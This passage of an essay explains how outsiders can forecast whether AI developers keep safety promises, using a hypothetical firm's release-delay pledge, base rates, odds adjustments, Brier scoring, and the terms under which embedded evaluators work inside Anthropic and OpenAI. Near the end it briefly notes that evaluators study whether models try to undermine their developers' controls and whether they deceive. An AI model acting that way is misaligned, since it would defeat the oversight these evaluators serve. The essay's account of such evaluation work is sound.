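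The forecaster should also decide in advance how to score unclear cases. If Larch weakens the promise before the end of 2028, that should count as a failure, because otherwise the company could avoid failing by weakening any promise it was about to break. If none of its models reaches the threshold, the question is void because the promise was never tested. Larch runs the tests that show whether a model has reached the threshold, so the forecaster might name someone else whose judgment would count.

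Readers of *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments (as of Oct. 28 2023) cause them...*, the prediction market on whether Anthropic would pause, raised problems of this kind. One asked whether a pause would count if it resulted from commitments Anthropic adopted later. Another, who put the chance of a pause long enough to solve the problem at only about 5 percent, feared that the company would stop for a month or two, make a token effort and carry on. That could count as a pause, so a question can be easy to check without measuring what people wanted from the promise.

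### A worked estimate

The next step is to find comparable promises and see how often companies kept them. The more closely the cases resemble Larch's promise, the fewer there are. More than a thousand firms had climate targets for 2020, but a climate target is not much like a promise to delay a release. Pledges to pause are much more similar, but the record covers only four large developers, all of which weakened or dropped their pledges.

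If none of four similar promises were kept, the next one may still be kept. A common correction for small samples adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which puts the chance at (0 + 1)/(4 + 2), or about 17 percent.

A base rate is easiest to adjust when converted into odds, the chance that a company keeps the promise divided by the chance that it doesn't. The forecaster multiplies the odds by a number above 1 for each factor that makes Larch more likely to keep its word than the companies in the class, and by a number below 1 for each factor that makes it less likely. If the final odds are R, the probability that Larch keeps its promise is R/(1 + R).

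The base rates in the table below come from the records of climate targets and AI promises. The adjustments are invented, so the estimates are only illustrative.

| Comparison class | Share kept | Odds | Adjustment for incentives | Adjustment for enforcement and checking | Estimate for Larch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate targets for 2020, leaving out those that disappeared | 88% | 7.19 | × 1/3 | × 1.5 | 78% |
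| The same targets, counting disappearances as failures | 61% | 1.55 | × 1/3 | × 1.5 | 44% |
| AI developers' promises, counted company by company | 42% | 0.73 | × 1/2 | × 1 | 27% |
| Four developers' pledges to pause | 17% | 0.20 | × 2 | × 1.5 | 38% |

The adjustment for incentives depends on the reference class. Holding back a finished model for 60 days is probably a bigger sacrifice than meeting a typical climate target or keeping most of the promises AI developers have kept, but a smaller one than an open-ended pause. The other adjustment is for how easily outsiders could catch and penalize a failure. Anyone can see when Larch releases a model, whereas hardly anyone noticed the missed climate targets. But it is hard to check when a model was "ready".

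The table doesn't adjust for Larch's power to amend its promise, because the companies in all four rows could also change or drop theirs. An adjustment should cover only differences between the new case and the reference class. A forecaster who starts from the pledges to pause and then lowers the estimate for Larch because it faces competition would count the competition twice, since the companies that made those pledges faced it too.

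The estimate ranges from 27 to 78 percent, depending on the reference class. The top row is a poor choice because Larch could also quietly drop its promise. The other three average about 36 percent. They are closer together than the base rates they started from, but one person chose all the adjustments, so the three estimates are not independent.

A spokesperson for Larch would be tempted to quote the first row, and a critic the unadjusted 17 percent in the last. Forecasters can guard against such selective choice in their own work by choosing their reference classes before looking up the base rates and publishing the result for each class.

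The estimate would be much higher if Larch could no longer amend the promise. Suppose it gave a regulator a binding undertaking, as SoftBank did when it bought ARM, and this tripled the odds that Larch keeps its word. The bottom three estimates would then rise to 70, 52 and 64 percent. Someone with only an hour might therefore do better to find out who can change the promise than to read interviews with the chief executive.

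Larch's apparent sincerity should move the estimate only slightly. A company can sincerely misjudge what it will do, and insincere companies try to sound sincere. Suppose 90 percent of the companies that eventually keep such a promise seem sincere when they make it, and so do 75 percent of those that eventually break it. Seeming sincere then multiplies the odds that Larch will keep its promise by 0.90/0.75, or 1.2, which raises the probability from 44 percent to 48 percent. Evidence that Larch has already booked a laboratory and left 60 days free in its release schedule should count for more, because an insincere company would have less reason to do either.

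All of these estimates assume that a model reaches the threshold. If there is a 50 percent chance of that by the end of 2028, and a 36 percent chance that Larch would then keep its word, the chance of a broken promise by that date is 0.5 × 0.64, or 32 percent. There is therefore a 68 percent chance that outsiders would see no breach, even though Larch would probably break the promise if a model reached the threshold.

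### Scoring a forecast

Once the answer is known, anyone can score the forecast. The Brier score for a single event is

(f − o)²,

where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. If the pause market resolves "no", its February 2025 price of 21 percent scores 0.21², or 0.044. Its October 2025 price of 11 percent scores 0.012, and a forecast of 50 percent would score 0.25.

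The outcome doesn't show that 11 percent was the better estimate, because the lower forecast always scores better after a "no", and a forecast of zero would have scored best. If the chance of a pause really was 21 percent, a forecaster who said 11 percent would still outscore one who said 21 percent in the 79 percent of cases with no pause.

The better forecaster would come out ahead only over many questions. If every question had a true chance of 21 percent, the average gap between the two forecasters' scores would be 0.01, but the gap on a single question would typically vary by about 0.08 around that average. It would take roughly 270 unrelated questions for the average gap to be twice its standard error, a usual minimum for ruling out luck. AI developers have made far fewer promises that outsiders can check, and those promises are related to one another. A very bad forecaster is easier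 to spot, because someone who says 95 percent and is wrong scores 0.90 on that question.

### What developers could publish

A developer could make itself easier to predict by publishing probabilities for its own decisions. For example, it might give a 30 percent chance that it will delay a release by at least a month for safety reasons next year. Anthropic expressed "moderate confidence" in finishing a security project on time, but outsiders can't score that forecast without a number.

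Suppose a company puts a 95 percent chance on keeping each of twenty promises, and keeps twelve. Its average Brier score would be 0.36, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by forecasting 50 percent every time. A forecast of 60 percent for each promise would have scored 0.24. After a few years of such scores, applicants and regulators would know how much to discount the company's assurances.

A company's estimate of the chance that it will keep its word should not come only from the chief executive. An anonymous poll of Anthropic's staff, for example, could have shown outsiders how much they disagreed with one another about the chance of a pause. But a company could improve its accuracy score by sticking to a plan it ought to change, as a central bank could when forecasting its own interest rates.

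Developers could also report every changed promise, with the old wording, the new wording and whether the promise has become weaker. Zhu found that companies' own accounts often leave this out. With a complete list, outsiders could estimate how long a typical promise lasts. If each revision of a policy has a probability w of weakening a given promise, the chance that n revisions leave it unweakened is (1 − w)ⁿ. If w is 15 percent, the promise has about a 52 percent chance of surviving four revisions. Anthropic revised its policy four times between March 2025 and April 2026, so a promise in such a document may not last long even when each revision looks modest.

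### Observers inside the company

Outsiders would learn most from someone who could watch a company decide whether to keep its word. According to a passage quoted in Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Amodei called on every frontier developer in September 2026 to give outside evaluators "employee-like access", partly so that they could verify "adherence to safety practices and commitments". He said Anthropic would do this whether or not others did. That month, Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

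Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving this kind of access. InternetUA's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот»* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

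That is an improvement on METR's earlier work with developers. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

Redactions can still remove most of what an outsider would want to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which gave it broader rights than the terms announced in October. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

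The chair of a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic to explain the missing information. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. Anthropic would not give it to the committee either. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

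Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions, because publishing methods that speed up AI research could make the race faster. But outsiders then have to rely on METR's judgment, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

OpenAI's evaluators work under tighter limits. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, names four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot.

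*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms on publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

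Restrictions on talking to employees make it much harder to predict whether a company will keep a promise, because the best evidence of a coming breach may be an engineer's remark that nobody has planned for a pause. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

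OpenAI's evaluators are also mostly studying its models rather than its promises. Apollo is investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, and Transluce is reviewing the company's tests for behavior such as deception. Their findings could show whether the condition in a conditional commitment has been met. METR, for example, judged that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. The findings would be less useful for judging whether OpenAI's leaders are preparing to do what they promised.

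The access is an example of a promise that changed as it came due. Sam Altman pledged on September 12 that evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. Mowshowitz thinks the pilot plausibly satisfies a separate OpenAI commitment under a White House accord, but not Altman's pledge. The pilot is only a first phase, so OpenAI could still do what Altman said. A forecaster who had written down the pledge in September, with a date and a list of what an employee can see, could now tell much more easily whether OpenAI was late or had backed down.

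Gyges objects that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has close social ties to AI companies' staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. This is a strong objection to treating METR as a regulator, but a witness can be useful without the power to stop anything. The greater danger for forecasting is that a company might end a witness's access just before breaking a promise. If the end of access is public, outsiders can immediately lower their estimates of whether the company will keep its word.

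### Does predicting a breach excuse it?

Publishing a low estimate could make a broken promise seem acceptable. If everyone gives Larch a 36 percent chance of keeping its word, its executives may later say that nobody should have been surprised. Some of Anthropic's defenders similarly argued that the company had always publicly reserved the right to revise its policy.

A forecast that a company will break its word could also help cause the breach. In the earlier example of two companies deciding whether to pause, each pauses only if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to do so. If both believed a forecast that each was 36 percent likely to pause, both would carry on. A company also has less trust to lose by breaking its word if the public already expects it to.

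These are real drawbacks, but keeping quiet has drawbacks too. An engineer who takes a job because of a promise is worse off if everyone who doubted it stayed silent. A low forecast may also prompt a regulator to ask for a binding commitment while the regulator still has something the company needs.

A company still owes what it promised, even when outsiders predict that it will break its word. Bagchi gives the example of someone who promises to pick up a friend. The friend may know from experience that the driver often forgets, and would be wise to keep a taxi number handy, but is still entitled to the ride.

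If Larch itself had published the 36 percent forecast alongside its promise, an engineer who joined anyway would have less to complain about. But Larch could then hardly have called the promise a commitment, and the promise would probably have attracted fewer engineers.
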